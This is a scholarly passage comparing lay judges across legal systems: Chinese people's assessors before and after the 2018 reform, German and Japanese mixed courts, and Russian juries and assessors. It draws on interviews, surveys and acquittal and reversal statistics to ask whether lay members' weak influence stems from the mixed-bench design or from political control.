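Assessors at Court W usually knew nothing about a case when the hearing began. They could not see the case file, and the court gave them no copy of the charges, which prosecutors often read aloud in a hurry. Most judges ignored the assessors. Few assessors asked questions, and some admitted that they barely understood the issues. Others feared that a mistake would spoil a solemn occasion. Xin He cites a newspaper report of a survey of 292 criminal cases, in which 98 per cent of assessors asked no questions during the hearing.

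Assessors did speak at the end of criminal trials, especially those of juveniles. An assessor in his early sixties described asking defendants whether they felt guilty towards their parents and wanted to apologise to the victim. Soviet jurists who saw assessors as educators would have approved, but these questions came too late to affect the evidence.

Most assessors took no part in any deliberation after the hearing. A clerk wrote minutes of a deliberation, usually recording the assessor's contribution as "agreed", and the assessor signed them. Sometimes the assessor signed after the court had announced the judgment and bound the file, a practice known as "make-up signing". Unless someone had appealed, one assessor could sign for another. A judge in Liaoning province said that the court there used to keep a personal seal for each assessor to save time.

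A clerk explained that assessors signed the minutes late because senior court officials might change a decision, usually by word of mouth, and minutes signed too early would then contradict the judgment. The assessors therefore had to wait for the judge's superiors to decide. On this account, the judge often did not have the final say either, and an assessor who persuaded the judge could still be overruled by someone who had not attended the trial.

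Late signing also shows that a court's own papers may reveal little about its deliberations. Court W's files record three people agreeing after a discussion that never took place. There is no proof that Soviet clerks produced similar records, and the Polish trainees had watched real deliberations.

Practice varied with how much courts could pay. In Jiangsu, Guangdong, Sichuan and Hainan, assessors sometimes took part in formal deliberations, which required a second trip to the court. Courts in Hainan could afford to pay 120 yuan a case, but one court there seated a single assessor with two judges so that the judges kept the majority. In a court in Sichuan, the judge often asked one assessor to speak first and, if the answer was unwelcome, gave his own view before the other assessor could speak. Soviet law required the judge to speak last to prevent this.

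The judges told Xin He that they could not share decisions with people who bore no responsibility for them. Their superiors could punish them for deciding cases wrongly and judged their work partly by how often parties appealed. Unlike some Polish judges, they did not expect to escape criticism by blaming the assessors.

### Three objections

Almost everyone whom Xin He asked said that no assessor had ever challenged a judge. There were three exceptions.

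The first case was a dispute over a flat. In 2000 a woman sold a colleague her right to buy subsidised housing for 10,000 yuan. Prices then tripled, and she sued to cancel the sale because the law forbade such deals. One of the assessors, a friend of the buyer, told the judge that the claim should fail unless the seller paid 70 per cent of the current price. The judge suspected a favour and asked why a mere assessor needed to say so much. The assessor took offence and enlisted the other assessor, and together they complained to the head of the division, who ordered a deliberation in which they outvoted the judge.

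Several days later the court asked both assessors to sign the minutes. She was so nervous that she signed without reading them. The other assessor signed after the judge offered him a cigarette and explained that "the court leader" disagreed with the assessors' opinion. They learned from the parties that the judgment had followed the judge's view. The court had ignored a lawful majority, although the judge had good reason to object to an assessor deciding a friend's case.

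In a 1991 dispute over transporting coal, the head of a small branch court sat with two assessors from a cotton factory. He invited his young clerk, who had no vote, to speak first and then contradicted her. One assessor said he agreed with the clerk. She recalled two decades later that this shocked everyone in the room. The head asked afterwards whether the assessor was out of his mind, and the judgment followed the head's opinion. The clerk did not make clear what the second assessor thought, so the two assessors may not have formed a majority against the judge.

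The third assessor was a retired deputy head of a district justice bureau. In his case, a woman had let her lover withdraw pocket money with her bank card, and after they fell out she found 80,000 yuan missing. Prosecutors charged the lover with fraud, and the charge later became theft. The assessor thought it should not be a criminal case if the man paid the money back. When a young judge brought him the minutes, he found an opinion under his name and told her he had never said it. She turned pale and replied that the court's leaders had made the decision and had even taken it to the adjudication committee, a body within the court that can decide difficult cases. He signed because he did not want to get her into trouble.

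In two of the three cases, the judges attributed the result to their superiors. They may have used this as an excuse, but another judge described real pressure from outside. A township government had ended a tenant's lease because it preferred a new tenant, and the township head had telephoned the court president. Two assessors who knew nothing of this insisted that the government had broken the contract. The judge told Xin He that there was no point in a formal deliberation with people who understood neither the law nor the politics of the case. It is hard to say how much the judge's legal knowledge and the official's call each contributed. Xin He blames both the judges' superior knowledge and the government's control over judges, which together are the "double whammy" of the title.

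### Extra assessors for angry litigants

One court in Guangdong province seated more assessors than usual when it expected trouble. Victims of medical malpractice often suspect the judges of bias, and an unfavourable ruling can set off a protest. In one case, four assessors and one judge settled the compensation for a man who had fallen into a coma during hospital treatment. In another, a man in his seventies sued his daughter for maintenance, three decades after abandoning her. Four assessors questioned him so sharply about the desertion that he accepted a settlement.

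The court's president grinned as she told Xin He that letting assessors decide pacified such litigants. This is direct evidence that an official seated lay judges to make a result more acceptable. Such evidence is very hard to find for the Soviet courts. The study did not interview the litigants, so only the president's word supports the claim that the practice worked.

The example also differs from the facade theory because, by the president's account, these assessors did decide the outcome. The court had little reason to stop them, since it probably cared more about avoiding a protest than about the exact sum a hospital paid. Xin He is more sceptical, arguing that assessors could decide only as the court wanted, because it chose both the cases and the assessors. The court used panels with four or more assessors in fewer than ten of its more than 10,000 cases a year. If the president had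 thought that ordinary assessors reassured litigants, she would have had little need for the larger panels.

### Where assessors made a difference

Assessors at Court W were most useful as mediators. In civil and family cases, some of the older ones began talking to the parties before the hearing. They used everyday language and knew more about family quarrels than a young judge did, and some judges envied how easily they got on with the parties. A former president of the Supreme People's Court said that more than 80 per cent of cases with assessors ended in a settlement. Without a comparable figure for cases heard by judges alone, this does not show that the assessors caused the settlements.

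Assessors occasionally changed a judge's mind. A retired man who lived next door to the court had sat in more than 250 cases over five years. No judge had ever asked him to a formal deliberation, but he remembered two cases in which a judge had taken his advice. One was a theft case that depended on how much the defendant had stolen. The other concerned a taxi driver who had hit a beggar and fled, then given herself up and paid his medical bills. The beggar died. The driver's husband was divorcing her and had sent their one-year-old to her parents, who brought the crying baby to the hearing. The assessor argued for a suspended sentence. The judge agreed and asked him to persuade the prosecutor, who had no objection.

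Xin He gives the assessor little credit, because jailing the mother would have left the judge with an awkward problem. But advocates often persuade judges by pointing out such problems, and the assessor's argument probably kept her out of prison. The example does show that such influence was rare. Two cases in 250 is less than 1 per cent, far below the share that observers in Poland recorded, and a faulty memory is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

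A much larger study found evidence against the view that assessors are powerless. Wang and Yu (2023), in *An Empirical Research on the Performance of People's Assessors in Adjudication*, analysed more than 360,000 criminal judgments and found that courts with assessors reached more lenient results. The effect varied with the mix of judges and assessors on the panel. Wang and Yu suggest that judges form strategic alliances with assessors and make up for the assessors' weaknesses when it suits the judges.

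The finding is plausible, since Polish assessors also usually wanted leniency. But courts decide which cases get assessors. *Caught between Professionalism and Populism* (Yu and Wang 2022), an earlier study of 23 million decisions from 2014 to 2016, found that courts tended to use them in routine cases without political significance. If those cases also involved less serious offenders, their sentences would be milder whatever the assessors did. The statistical finding is therefore only as strong as the matching of the cases, although its large sample may well show small effects that 11 interviews would not.

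### Larger panels with a narrower vote

Chinese officials knew about the silent assessors and tried to fix the problem. Fifty courts began testing new rules in 2015, and the legislature passed the People's Assessors Law in April 2018. *Lay Judges in China under the New People's Assessors Law* (Pißler, 2020) lists fighting corruption, educating citizens and building trust in the courts among the law's aims. The law lowered the usual educational requirement to a high-school diploma and had assessors chosen mainly at random. It also created panels of three judges and four assessors for public-interest lawsuits and for certain cases with a major social impact, including serious crimes.

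On the ordinary panel of three, assessors still vote on everything. On the panel of seven, they vote with the judges on the facts but may only give an opinion on the law, according to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law. The site's *In China, What Can People's Assessors Do?* (2021) states that the panel itself decides which questions are factual and, when unsure, treats a question as one of fact.

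On the new panel, four assessors can therefore outvote three judges on whether the defendant did what the prosecution alleges, but they have no vote on the sentence. Assessors in the Soviet and Polish studies had been most active on sentences. They had seldom argued about guilt and had usually left it to the judge.

Miao visited three of the pilot courts in 2017, surveyed 98 assessors and interviewed 40 judges. One court selected 213 assessors from a pool of 200,000 residents through two random draws, screening and interviews. The three courts checked, among other things, whether candidates had ever petitioned against the authorities. Party members made up 55 per cent of the assessors surveyed, compared with about 6 per cent of the population. Miao calls the result "controllable randomness".

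About 60 per cent of the assessors stayed silent throughout both trial and deliberation, and 49 per cent thought they had no significant effect on results. Some 32 per cent signed minutes without ever taking part in a discussion. That share is high, but it suggests that deliberation was more common in these courts than at Court W. One judge said the court would not call back an assessor who repeatedly refused to cooperate.

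Many judges disliked the newcomers. One complained about a peasant woman who stood up in the middle of a trial and said she had to go home and cook lunch for her granddaughter. Another estimated that fewer than 10 per cent of them took their duties seriously. A court official replied that overworked judges exaggerated such problems because they "don't want troublemakers". An illiterate shepherd who had served as an assessor told Miao that he was proud to represent ordinary people and that many others in his village wanted the chance.

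The Supreme People's Court promoted the reform with a television advertisement, and local courts paid for short films and a social-media campaign. The Court reported that all 50 courts had finished their random selection by April 2017, but one of Miao's three courts had not started by that summer. Its administrator said the court had told its superiors this. The reform was heavily publicized but little checked, which fits the facade theory.

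However, officials ordered larger panels and told the pilot courts to let assessors read the file and speak first in deliberation, none of which was necessary if they wanted only a show. Miao reports that the final law dropped these last two safeguards after local judges had resisted the reform. She concludes that the national leadership valued the assessors for the legitimacy they lent the courts, while local judges valued them as labour. A judge in one pilot court described the arrangement similarly and said that everyone chose to ignore the difference.

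### What has changed since 2018

Later surveys suggest that assessors are better informed than those at Court W were, but not much more talkative. The best sample is in Fan Chuanming's *Applying the Assessor System under the Idea of Deliberative Judicial Democracy* (2024). Between October 2022 and March 2023, Fan's team interviewed 102 of the 323 assessors in a prosperous coastal city, chosen at random. About 39 per cent said that they often read the file before a trial, and 28 per cent said that they occasionally did. The most common reason given for not reading it was that the court had failed to notify the assessor in time. More than half rarely or never questioned the parties or witnesses.

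The city's wealth may explain some of the improvement, since richer courts treated assessors better even before the reform. Courts also kept some control over selection. About 51 per cent of the assessors had applied or been recommended, well above the legal limit of 20 per cent. Nearly half said that a judge or clerk from the division trying the case picked the assessors for it.

Courts have continued to rely on the same assessors. Fan cites an analysis of criminal judgments in which the busiest fifth of assessors took part in 77 per cent of the cases with assessors, and a study of a single district where the busiest fifth did 92 per cent of the work. Zhang Wei's *Substantive Participation of People's Assessors in Trials* (2024) draws on a survey of S Province to which 2,540 assessors replied. Some said they had never sat on a case. Others said they had never seen a file before a hearing,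 or complained that judges hardly asked for their opinion and used them as ornaments who signed judgments.

Zhang contrasts these complaints with a reform court in C County, in the same province. It drew assessors by lot for each case, limited them to 20 cases a year, called them in to read the file three days before the hearing and gave them a list of the disputed facts. In the first 18 months, assessors sat in 194 cases, up from 98 in the 18 months before. The appeal rate in these cases fell from about 20 to 9 per cent. Zhang takes this as a sign that the assessors had a real effect on trials. But a change in the kinds of cases could also explain the fall, and the figures do not show whether assessors changed any decisions. Zhang was also working under a research contract with the court.

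There is better evidence that the seven-member panels changed behaviour. Gao Tong (2024), in *The Influence of Panel Structure on Assessors' Participation in Criminal Cases*, analysed more than 1,700 questionnaires and found that assessors participated more meaningfully in larger panels with a higher proportion of lay members. Assessors in C County likewise told Zhang that they did not dare to speak when they sat alone with two judges. These answers support the Vladivostok researcher who wanted six assessors on the bench, but they don't show how often assessors outvoted anyone.

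In S Province, 70 per cent of the 2,343 assessors who answered a later questionnaire had never sat on a panel of seven. Fan cites a study of 1,939 published cases from 2020 to early 2023 that ended in a life sentence. Courts tried 72 per cent of them without assessors and only 1.3 per cent, about 25 cases, with a panel of seven. The same study found that 91 per cent of the cases before panels of seven were prosecutions combined with a public-interest claim, most of them over environmental damage. Fan describes the great majority of these as simple cases without much social impact. They went to panels of seven because the law requires one for every public-interest lawsuit, whereas for serious crimes the court decides whether the social impact is great enough.

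Official figures show a recent increase from this very low level. By the end of 2024, assessors had taken part in 14.06 million cases under the new law, including 35,000 before seven-member panels, according to *SPC Releases Typical Cases Involving People's Assessors* (China Justice Observer, 2025). *China enlists 340,000 people's assessors, top court says* (Cao, 2026) gives totals of about 15 million and more than 43,000 a year later. If the two sets of figures are comparable, seven-member panels heard almost 1 per cent of the cases with assessors in 2025, up from an average of 0.25 per cent before. The same figures imply that assessors sat in roughly 0.9 million cases that year, less than half the earlier annual average.

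The Supreme People's Court publicises the most notorious of these trials, such as that of Yu Huaying, who was executed in 2025 for abducting and selling 17 children. According to China Justice Observer, the four assessors and three judges considered such cases in terms of public order, good morals and ethics. The assessors had no vote on the death sentence, but they would probably have supported it given the public anger at Yu, so the trial is little evidence of whether a panel of seven would resist a judge.

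Assessors with specialist knowledge are in a stronger position. In one of the court's examples for 2025, an assessor with medical training gave an independent opinion on whether a laboratory-animal worker's herpes B infection counted as a work injury. Song Qiaoli, an assessor at the Beijing Intellectual Property Court who knows physics and semiconductor equipment, reads the files in advance and discusses the technical questions with the judges, according to Dawn's *People's assessors in Chinese judicial system*. In such cases, the small-group theory that predicts deference to the judge predicts more influence for the assessor, because she has knowledge the judge lacks.

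## Comparing court designs to separate the effect of the mixed bench from that of the regime

Fieldwork in Chinese courts could not easily show whether assessors stayed quiet because the judges knew more or because the government controlled the judges, since both conditions were present. Research on Soviet courts has the same problem. In other countries the two conditions occur separately. Germany has mixed courts in a democracy, and since 1993 Russia has had juries that deliberate without a judge, although its judges have never become fully independent.

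### Professional knowledge or political control

Kutnjak Ivković, whose theory predicts deference to legal knowledge, attributes lay judges' weak influence to the mixed bench itself. In Xin He's summary, she argues that lay judges play a minimal part in decisions in every mixed court. Lempert (2007), in *The Internationalization of Lay Legal Decision-Making*, emphasises politics, using Thaman's example of Russian juries. Xin He summarises Lempert as arguing that an authoritarian government is too wary of losing control to let lay people decide independently.

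If Kutnjak Ivković is right, Soviet assessors would have stayed quiet even under a freely elected government. By Lempert's account, letting them deliberate without the judge would have achieved little, because officials would have found another way to get the verdicts they wanted. Both could be right, and Xin He combines them in a table that sorts courts by design and by the government they serve.

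| | Lay people decide separately | Lay people decide with judges |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic government | Important role: juries in common-law countries | Limited role: Germany, Japan |
| Authoritarian government | Role cut back by various means: Cuba's popular tribunals, Russia's juries | Marginal role: the Soviet Union, China |

Xin He built the table from these examples, so they cannot also confirm it. A better test keeps either the court design or the government the same and changes the other.

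### The same bench in a democracy

The German *Schöffengericht*, a criminal court for cases likely to bring two to four years in prison, closely resembles a Soviet people's court. Machura (2016), in *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal*, describes a bench of one professional judge and two assessors, who serve for several years and usually sit four to eight days a year. Normally only the judge has read the file. A conviction needs a two-thirds majority, so the two assessors can block a conviction the judge wants. Rennig (2001), in *Influence of Lay Assessors and Giving Reasons for the Judgement*, points out that they can even convict against the judge's vote, but that their chance of prevailing is close to zero unless they agree with each other.

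*Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (Casper and Zeisel, 1972) is the classic study of these courts. It found that assessors rarely influenced the verdict on guilt but had some influence on the sentence, according to *Judgment by Peers* (Hans and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on lay judges around the world. Assessors in Vladivostok and Poland were also more active on sentences. The pattern therefore seems to come from how mixed courts work rather than from communism.

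German assessors rarely disagree with the professional judges. In one study that Machura cites, they would have preferred a different decision in only 4 to 5 per cent of cases. Yet more than 70 per cent of the assessors whom Machura surveyed in the criminal courts of Bochum and Frankfurt said that at least some of their cases would have ended differently without lay judges. These findings are compatible, because an assessor who hears 60 cases and disagrees in one out of 20 will remember three disagreements, and needs to have prevailed in only one of them to give that answer.

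Some of this agreement is probably genuine. Machura notes that prosecutors and courts filter out many disputed cases before trial, and that assessors tend to be well-educated, middle-class people in their fifties and sixties whose values resemble the judge's. But German judges can also persuade assessors in the same ways Soviet judges could. They can tell the assessors how courts usually decide such cases, which the assessors cannot check, or warn them that the appeal court will disagree.

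Poland fits badly into Xin He's table, because hidden observers found that its assessors influenced about two judgments in five under a communist government. The German research does not suggest that assessors there had more influence. The measures differ, since the Polish observers counted influence on any part of the judgment, while the German figures come largely from assessors' own reports. Even so, the Polish result makes it hard to maintain that a mixed court under a one-party state must be weaker than one in a democracy. The label "authoritarian" covers both Warsaw in 1965 and Shaanxi in 2012, although assessors in Shaanxi hardly deliberated at all.

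An acquittal rate is weak evidence of political control, as Japan's mixed courts show. In 2009, after several wrongful convictions in death-penalty cases, Japan introduced a court of six lay people and three professional judges for serious crimes. Decisions require a majority that includes at least one professional. Hans and colleagues report that the conviction rate has not fallen below 98 per cent since then. That is close to the rate in late Soviet courts, although party secretaries do not telephone judges in Japan. Japanese prosecutors are known for dropping doubtful cases, which may explain most of the high rate. The Soviet rate alone is likewise not enough to establish whether the party, the investigators or the design of the bench was the cause.

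### Traces of the old regime

In Germany, too, courts of the same design can be compared across regions with different political pasts. Machura surveyed lay judges in the administrative courts of Hesse, in the former West Germany, and Saxony-Anhalt, in the former East, all working under the same democratic constitution. The eastern lay judges were more inclined to defer to authority. Lay judges who were more deferential voiced dissent less often, but deference had only a small effect overall. Similarly, Hungarian assessors seemed somewhat less passive in 2015–16 than under communism in the 1960s.

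These comparisons suggest that a communist past makes assessors somewhat more timid, but that most of the deference on a mixed bench remains after the change to democracy. This favours Kutnjak Ivković's explanation, as does Machura's finding that lay judges' influence varies with their knowledge under the same government. In German administrative courts, which let lay judges read the files, those who had read at least part of the file got a dissenting opinion accepted more often than those who had not. Professional judges also have more respect for lay judges in the commercial and juvenile courts, because these lay judges bring experience of business or education.

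Machura considers it proven that assessors need a clear majority to have their full influence. When they are outnumbered, the professionals, who may have worked together for years, can settle the case among themselves. Soviet assessors were in the majority but had little of the knowledge that would have helped them use it.

German judges who fear losing a vote have sometimes cheated. Machura lists presiding judges who found a pretext to postpone a case to avoid working with the assigned assessors, and others who revealed in open court that they had been outvoted. Some put obvious mistakes into the written judgment so that a higher court would have to overturn it, a trick Russian judges later used against juries. The German cases are isolated, but professional judges can evidently resent lay colleagues even without a dictatorship.

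### Russia's juries and assessors side by side

Lay courts without professional judges are rare under authoritarian governments. Cuba set up popular tribunals in 1962 because its new government distrusted the old legal system and its judges. According to Xin He, part-time lay judges decided cases by "common sense" and collective needs. But each tribunal had jurisdiction only over its own small territory, and revolutionary tribunals heard the political cases. The government tolerated independent lay judges where it had little interest in the result, and it abandoned the experiment after about ten years.

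Russia provides much better evidence because two kinds of lay court operated there at the same time. In October 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the Russian legislature approved a judicial reform plan that included bringing back juries. Juries began work in nine regions in 1993 and 1994, while mixed courts of a judge and two assessors continued to hear other cases. The twelve jurors deliberated without the judge. If they had not agreed unanimously within three hours, they could decide by majority, and a tie counted in the defendant's favour.

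Thaman reports that 18.2 per cent of jury trials in 1994 ended in acquittal, compared with about 1 per cent of other trials. Over the next four years the jury acquittal rate ranged from 14 to 23 per cent. One defence lawyer estimated that between 20 and 40 per cent of defendants benefited if partial acquittals, such as a conviction on a lesser charge, were included. Thaman attributes the acquittals mainly to jurors recognising how poor the police investigations were and often believing defendants who said that the police had forced them to confess.

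This suggests that assessors would have acquitted many more people if they had deliberated without the judge. It does not prove it, because the jury courts also differed from the mixed courts in other ways.

Juries and mixed courts differed first in the cases they tried. Juries tried crimes punishable by more than 15 years in prison or by death, and all but 12 of their first 109 trials involved capital charges. Mixed courts tried crimes punishable by five to 15 years, and single judges tried the rest. Comparing juries with assessors therefore mostly means comparing murders with lesser crimes, and the evidence in a murder case may be easier or harder to doubt than in other cases.

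Panels of three professional judges could also try the gravest crimes, which makes them a fairer comparison. From 1994 to 1998 these panels tried 1,564 people and acquitted none. They sent 22 people's cases back to the investigators and convicted the rest. At the juries' average acquittal rate of about 19 per cent, they would have acquitted nearly 300 people.

Defendants chose between the two, however. Those who claimed that the police had beaten false confessions out of them had far more reason to ask for a jury than those who had confessed freely, so juries probably saw more of the doubtful cases. But this can hardly account for a rate of zero, because it would mean that every defendant with a good case had chosen a jury, and many had not. In *Lay Adjudication in Europe*, Jackson and Kovalev (2016) found that some Russian defence lawyers steered their clients away from juries because they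 felt more at ease with judges, even when the chance of winning was tiny.

Jury trials also came with new rules, under which the prosecution and defence were supposed to compete on equal terms before a neutral judge, who had to exclude illegally obtained evidence. The constitution of 1993 promised these protections to every defendant, but they did little for those tried by judges. In the first quarter of 2004, juries acquitted in 21 per cent of trials and other courts in 0.5 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because from 2002 defendants in less serious cases could accept the charges in return for a shorter trial, and their convictions count in the judges' total. Another estimate, for 2005, puts the acquittal rate at 18 per cent for juries and 3 per cent for professional judges, which is still a sixfold difference.

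The effect of a jury is hard to separate from that of the trial rules, even in principle, because a jury changes how the trial runs as well as who votes at the end. Jurors have not read the file, so the prosecutor has to present the evidence aloud and the witnesses have to appear. A judge who has studied the file can rely on it instead.

The voting rule cannot explain why juries acquitted more often than courts with assessors. Suppose each lay person independently doubts the defendant's guilt in 30 per cent of cases. Both assessors on a bench of three would then have doubts in 9 per cent of cases, and could outvote the judge to acquit. At least six of twelve jurors would have doubts in about 12 per cent. If assessors had voted as freely as jurors, the two courts should have acquitted at broadly similar rates, but the mixed courts acquitted in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The calculation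 is only a rough guide, because jurors share their impressions and cases differ, but it suggests that assessors lost their influence during the discussion rather than through the voting rule.

Russian courts never randomly assigned similar defendants to juries and to assessors, which would have been the ideal experiment. The evidence still strongly suggests that having lay people decide apart from judges had an effect, though it does not show exactly how large. This result fits Kutnjak Ivković's explanation but not a strict version of Lempert's, because the judges in both kinds of court answered to the same superiors.

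### The judges who wanted juries

Pomorski studied courts in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk in the late 1990s. Thaman reports his finding that the judges there knew how bad the investigations were, but also knew that the higher court would overturn any acquittal if the prosecutor appealed. In effect, the judges only chose the sentence. The assessors, mostly pensioners, had little influence. Many of the judges looked forward to juries, which would decide guilt in their place.

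A jury can protect a judge better than assessors can, because everyone knows that the jury alone decided to acquit. Some Polish judges had blamed assessors for lenient sentences, but those judges had also signed the judgments, whereas a Russian judge who presided over a jury acquittal could truthfully say that he had not voted.

Jackson and Kovalev found that most judges and prosecutors, and virtually all law-enforcement agencies, opposed the juries, while the vast majority of defence lawyers supported them. Jackson and Kovalev attribute much of this opposition to a legal culture in which the court's task is to establish the truth and punish the guilty, so an acquittal looks like a failure.

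### Undoing the verdict

Russian prosecutors and victims may appeal against an acquittal, and the Supreme Court freely reversed acquittals on such appeals. The reversal figures that Thaman collected from court reports are not all comparable, because in some years they cover only the acquittals that were appealed.

| Year | Jury trials ending in acquittal | Acquittals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 14.3% | 17.3% |
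| 1996 | 19.1% | 34.2% of those appealed |
| 1997 | 22.9% | 48.6% of those appealed |
| 1998 | 20.6% | 66% of those appealed |
| 2001 | 15.6% | 43% |
| 2003 | 15% | 24% |

The court reversed convictions far less often than acquittals: 6.7 per cent in 2001 and 5 per cent in 2003. It could search the whole file for mistakes that neither side had raised, and it could reverse a verdict over a mistake that had not influenced the jury. In the first three years, 43 per cent of all reversals concerned the list of questions the judge had put to the jurors. In other cases the court objected that a juror had not mentioned a relative's criminal record, although having such a relative did not disqualify anyone from serving.

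These rules let judges create grounds for appealing an acquittal they did not want. One judge told the researcher Karnozova that he deliberately left part of the prosecution's evidence out of his summing-up. If the jury acquitted, the prosecutor could then appeal on the ground that the judge had been unfair.

The reversals reduced the juries' effect but did not eliminate it. In 2001 juries acquitted in 15.6 per cent of trials and the Supreme Court let 57 per cent of acquittals stand, so about 9 per cent of jury trials ended in an acquittal that survived. That was still many times the acquittal rate in other courts. A reversal also led to a new trial, and the new jury could acquit again.

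In one such case, Moscow prosecutors accused two businessmen, Poddubnyi and Babkov, of smuggling cigarettes. Jackson and Kovalev recount that after a jury acquitted both men, prosecutors summoned almost all the jurors and questioned them about their votes. Some jurors told a newspaper that investigators had threatened them with arrest. Russian law protects jurors from interrogation and forbids them to disclose what others said in the jury room. The Supreme Court overturned the acquittal, but the next jury acquitted the men again.

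In Bryansk, police officers visited the homes of all the jurors who had acquitted a man named Khakhulin of murdering a policeman. Three of the twelve signed statements saying that the wording of the questions had confused them, and the Supreme Court quashed the acquittal. Police could put pressure on these jurors only after the verdict because the jury had deliberated in private, whereas an assessor deliberated in front of the judge.

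Sometimes a judge prevented the verdict from taking effect. When a jury acquitted two men, Vlasov and Klevachev, of blowing up a passenger train, the judge did not let the foreman read the verdict aloud and later dismissed the jury. In the trial of nine alleged members of a gang of contract killers, another judge sent the jurors back three times to correct "errors". By midnight they had spent more than 12 hours in the jury room, and the foreman asked to stop so that some could catch the last train. Two jurors did not return the next morning, and the judge dismissed the jury.

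Some criticism of the juries was justified. They acquitted Russian officers accused of murdering Chechen civilians, including Captain Ulman, whose case involved six victims. They also acquitted young Russians accused of hate crimes against ethnic minorities. Jurors who deliberate without a judge can act on their prejudices as well as their doubts. The higher acquittal rate is therefore evidence that juries were independent, but not by itself evidence that they delivered better justice.

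### Keeping cases away from jurors

Prosecutors found it easier to avoid a jury than to overturn its verdict. The charge determined whether a defendant could ask for a jury, so prosecutors could sometimes remove that right by reducing the charge. Jackson and Kovalev describe a case in which several people were accused of throwing sulphuric acid over a beauty contest finalist. The prosecution reduced the charge from attempted aggravated murder to deliberately causing grievous bodily harm because it expected a jury to acquit. The lower charge carried a lighter sentence but made a conviction much more likely.

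Judges also talked defendants out of jury trials. Supreme Court judges and officials of several regional courts told Kovalev that some presiding judges offered an unofficial deal at the preliminary hearing, such as a milder sentence in exchange for giving up the jury, with only the judge's word to back it. The share of defendants who asked for a jury and then changed their minds rose from 13.8 per cent in 2003 to 25.8 per cent in 2012.

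At the end of 2008 parliament took terrorism and espionage cases away from juries. Supporters of the law argued that juries in the North Caucasus acquitted too often because of clan loyalty, hostility to the government and intimidation, but they gave parliament no data on this. In an earlier espionage case, a jury in Krasnoyarsk acquitted the scientist Valentin Danilov at the end of 2003. The Supreme Court reversed the acquittal, and he was convicted at a secret trial in 2004.

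The number of defendants before juries fell from 1,605 in 2007 to 508 in 2013. In 2007, 2,021 defendants asked for a jury and 416 later withdrew the request. In 2013, 654 asked and 146 withdrew. These figures do not separate the effect of the 2008 law from that of other changes in the juries' jurisdiction. However, pressure from judges to withdraw explains little of the fall, since the share of defendants who withdrew hardly changed.

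The dates suggest that Lempert's account of an authoritarian government protecting itself is only part of the explanation. The Supreme Court was already reversing two-thirds of the challenged acquittals in 1998, before Vladimir Putin became president and while the government was still promoting judicial reform. Judges and prosecutors were defending their own way of working. The political leadership later restricted juries too, by removing the crimes that concerned it most from jury trial.

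Democracies have restricted juries too. Britain abolished them for terrorism cases in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, also citing intimidation, and Spain keeps such cases from juries. Denmark replaced its jury with a mixed court, and Norway's last jury verdict came in 2019. Uruguay abolished its juries after one acquitted a prominent businessman. Jackson and Kovalev conclude that democratic government may be necessary for a working jury but is not enough. Russia differed more in the routine reversal of acquittals and the pressure on individual jurors than in the restrictions themselves.

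### Assessors chosen by lot

While juries were acquitting people charged with murder, the Russian parliament also tried to repair the mixed court. A law of January 2000 replaced workplace elections of assessors with a random draw from the list of voters. It limited each assessor to 14 days of service a year, or to a single case if that took longer. Thaman favours such limits because assessors who serve repeatedly get used to convicting and form close ties with the judge.

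The reform dealt with two weaknesses of the Soviet system. Drawing assessors at random kept party officials, managers and judges from picking obedient people, and short service kept assessors from becoming part of the court's staff. But the judge still deliberated with the assessors, and the bench still had only two of them. A survey in the Rostov region of southern Russia found that assessors under the new rules could read the files but decided cases quickly, with little time to understand the details.

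Some courts ignored the limit on assessors' service. According to Thaman, a violation of this kind led the European Court of Human Rights to rule against Russia in *Posokhov v. Russia*. A court that can keep assessors for as long as it likes can keep the ones who agree with the judge, and the lottery then decides only who is on the list. The court in Shaanxi had reached the same result by telephoning its favourite assessors.

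The new law had little time to work, because in December 2001 the president signed a new criminal procedure code that extended juries to nearly the whole country and abolished the mixed court. Financial and labour problems had already weakened the assessor system. Soviet factories had released staff for court service, but private employers did not want to, so the government had let single judges hear lesser cases from 1992. After 2001 single judges also took over most of the mixed courts' work.

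Sergei Pashin, the main author of the 1993 jury law, criticized the abolition of assessors. He had sat with them for five years as a judge of the Moscow City Court and called it a "good experience". His praise carries some weight because he was the leading advocate of juries, the rival institution. But Pashin was an unusual judge. He said he had refused orders from prosecutors and the court's president to overlook obvious signs of torture in a kidnapping case, and that his superiors had twice tried to dismiss him. A judge in that position needs allies on the bench and has good reason to listen to them. His account is consistent with the Polish evidence that assessors could contribute when the judge let them, but it provides little evidence of how they fared beside a judge who followed orders.

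Thaman would have kept a reformed mixed court for offences punishable by more than five years in prison. Some Russian jurists proposed a bench of one judge and five assessors. In 1989 the jurist Petrukhin suggested that the mixed court deliberate in open court, so that the judge could not bully the assessors in private. Each proposal would have given the assessors some of a jury's protection while keeping the judge on the bench.

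### Real power over very few cases

The abolition of people's assessors left ordinary Russians with more influence in far fewer trials. Pashin predicted that lay people would take part in 0.8 per cent of criminal cases under the new code, but in 2005 juries heard about 600 of 1.1 million, or roughly 0.05 per cent. Mixed courts cost less than juries and can hear a much larger share of cases. In Germany, according to Machura, they hear 11 per cent of criminal cases in the county courts and all those that begin in the regional courts. The United States can afford juries only because plea bargains settle more than 90 per cent of cases.

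A jury also needs many more people to turn up. When the Moscow Regional Court needed four juries at about the same time in 2003, only 60 of 1,200 candidates agreed to come. Those 60 may have had more free time or a stronger interest in the courts than the rest.

Russia later widened the right to a jury again with a law passed in June 2016. Since June 2018, juries of six have sat in the district courts, where people's assessors once did most of their work. The regional courts now use eight jurors instead of twelve. Smaller juries cost less and are easier to assemble, which partly solves the problem of scale, but they do not change who chooses the charge or who hears the appeal.

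The chapter *The Russian Jury Trial* (2021) traces a similar pattern over 155 years. Several Russian governments, from the tsars onwards, used juries to make the courts more legitimate in citizens' eyes while controlling them through legislation and the judges. A jury can therefore serve as a facade too, but the state runs a much greater risk of public acquittals with jurors than it did with assessors.

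Officials seem to have understood that lay people are less independent in a mixed court than on a jury. In 2009 Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's investigative agency, proposed turning the jury into a mixed court in which half the members would be professional judges, because the jury "does not satisfy the expectations" people had of it. Adding judges would have achieved little if he thought lay people were equally independent in both kinds of court. Kazakhstan and Ukraine used the more democratic name "jury" for new courts in which lay people sit and vote with professional judges, who find such a bench easier to lead.

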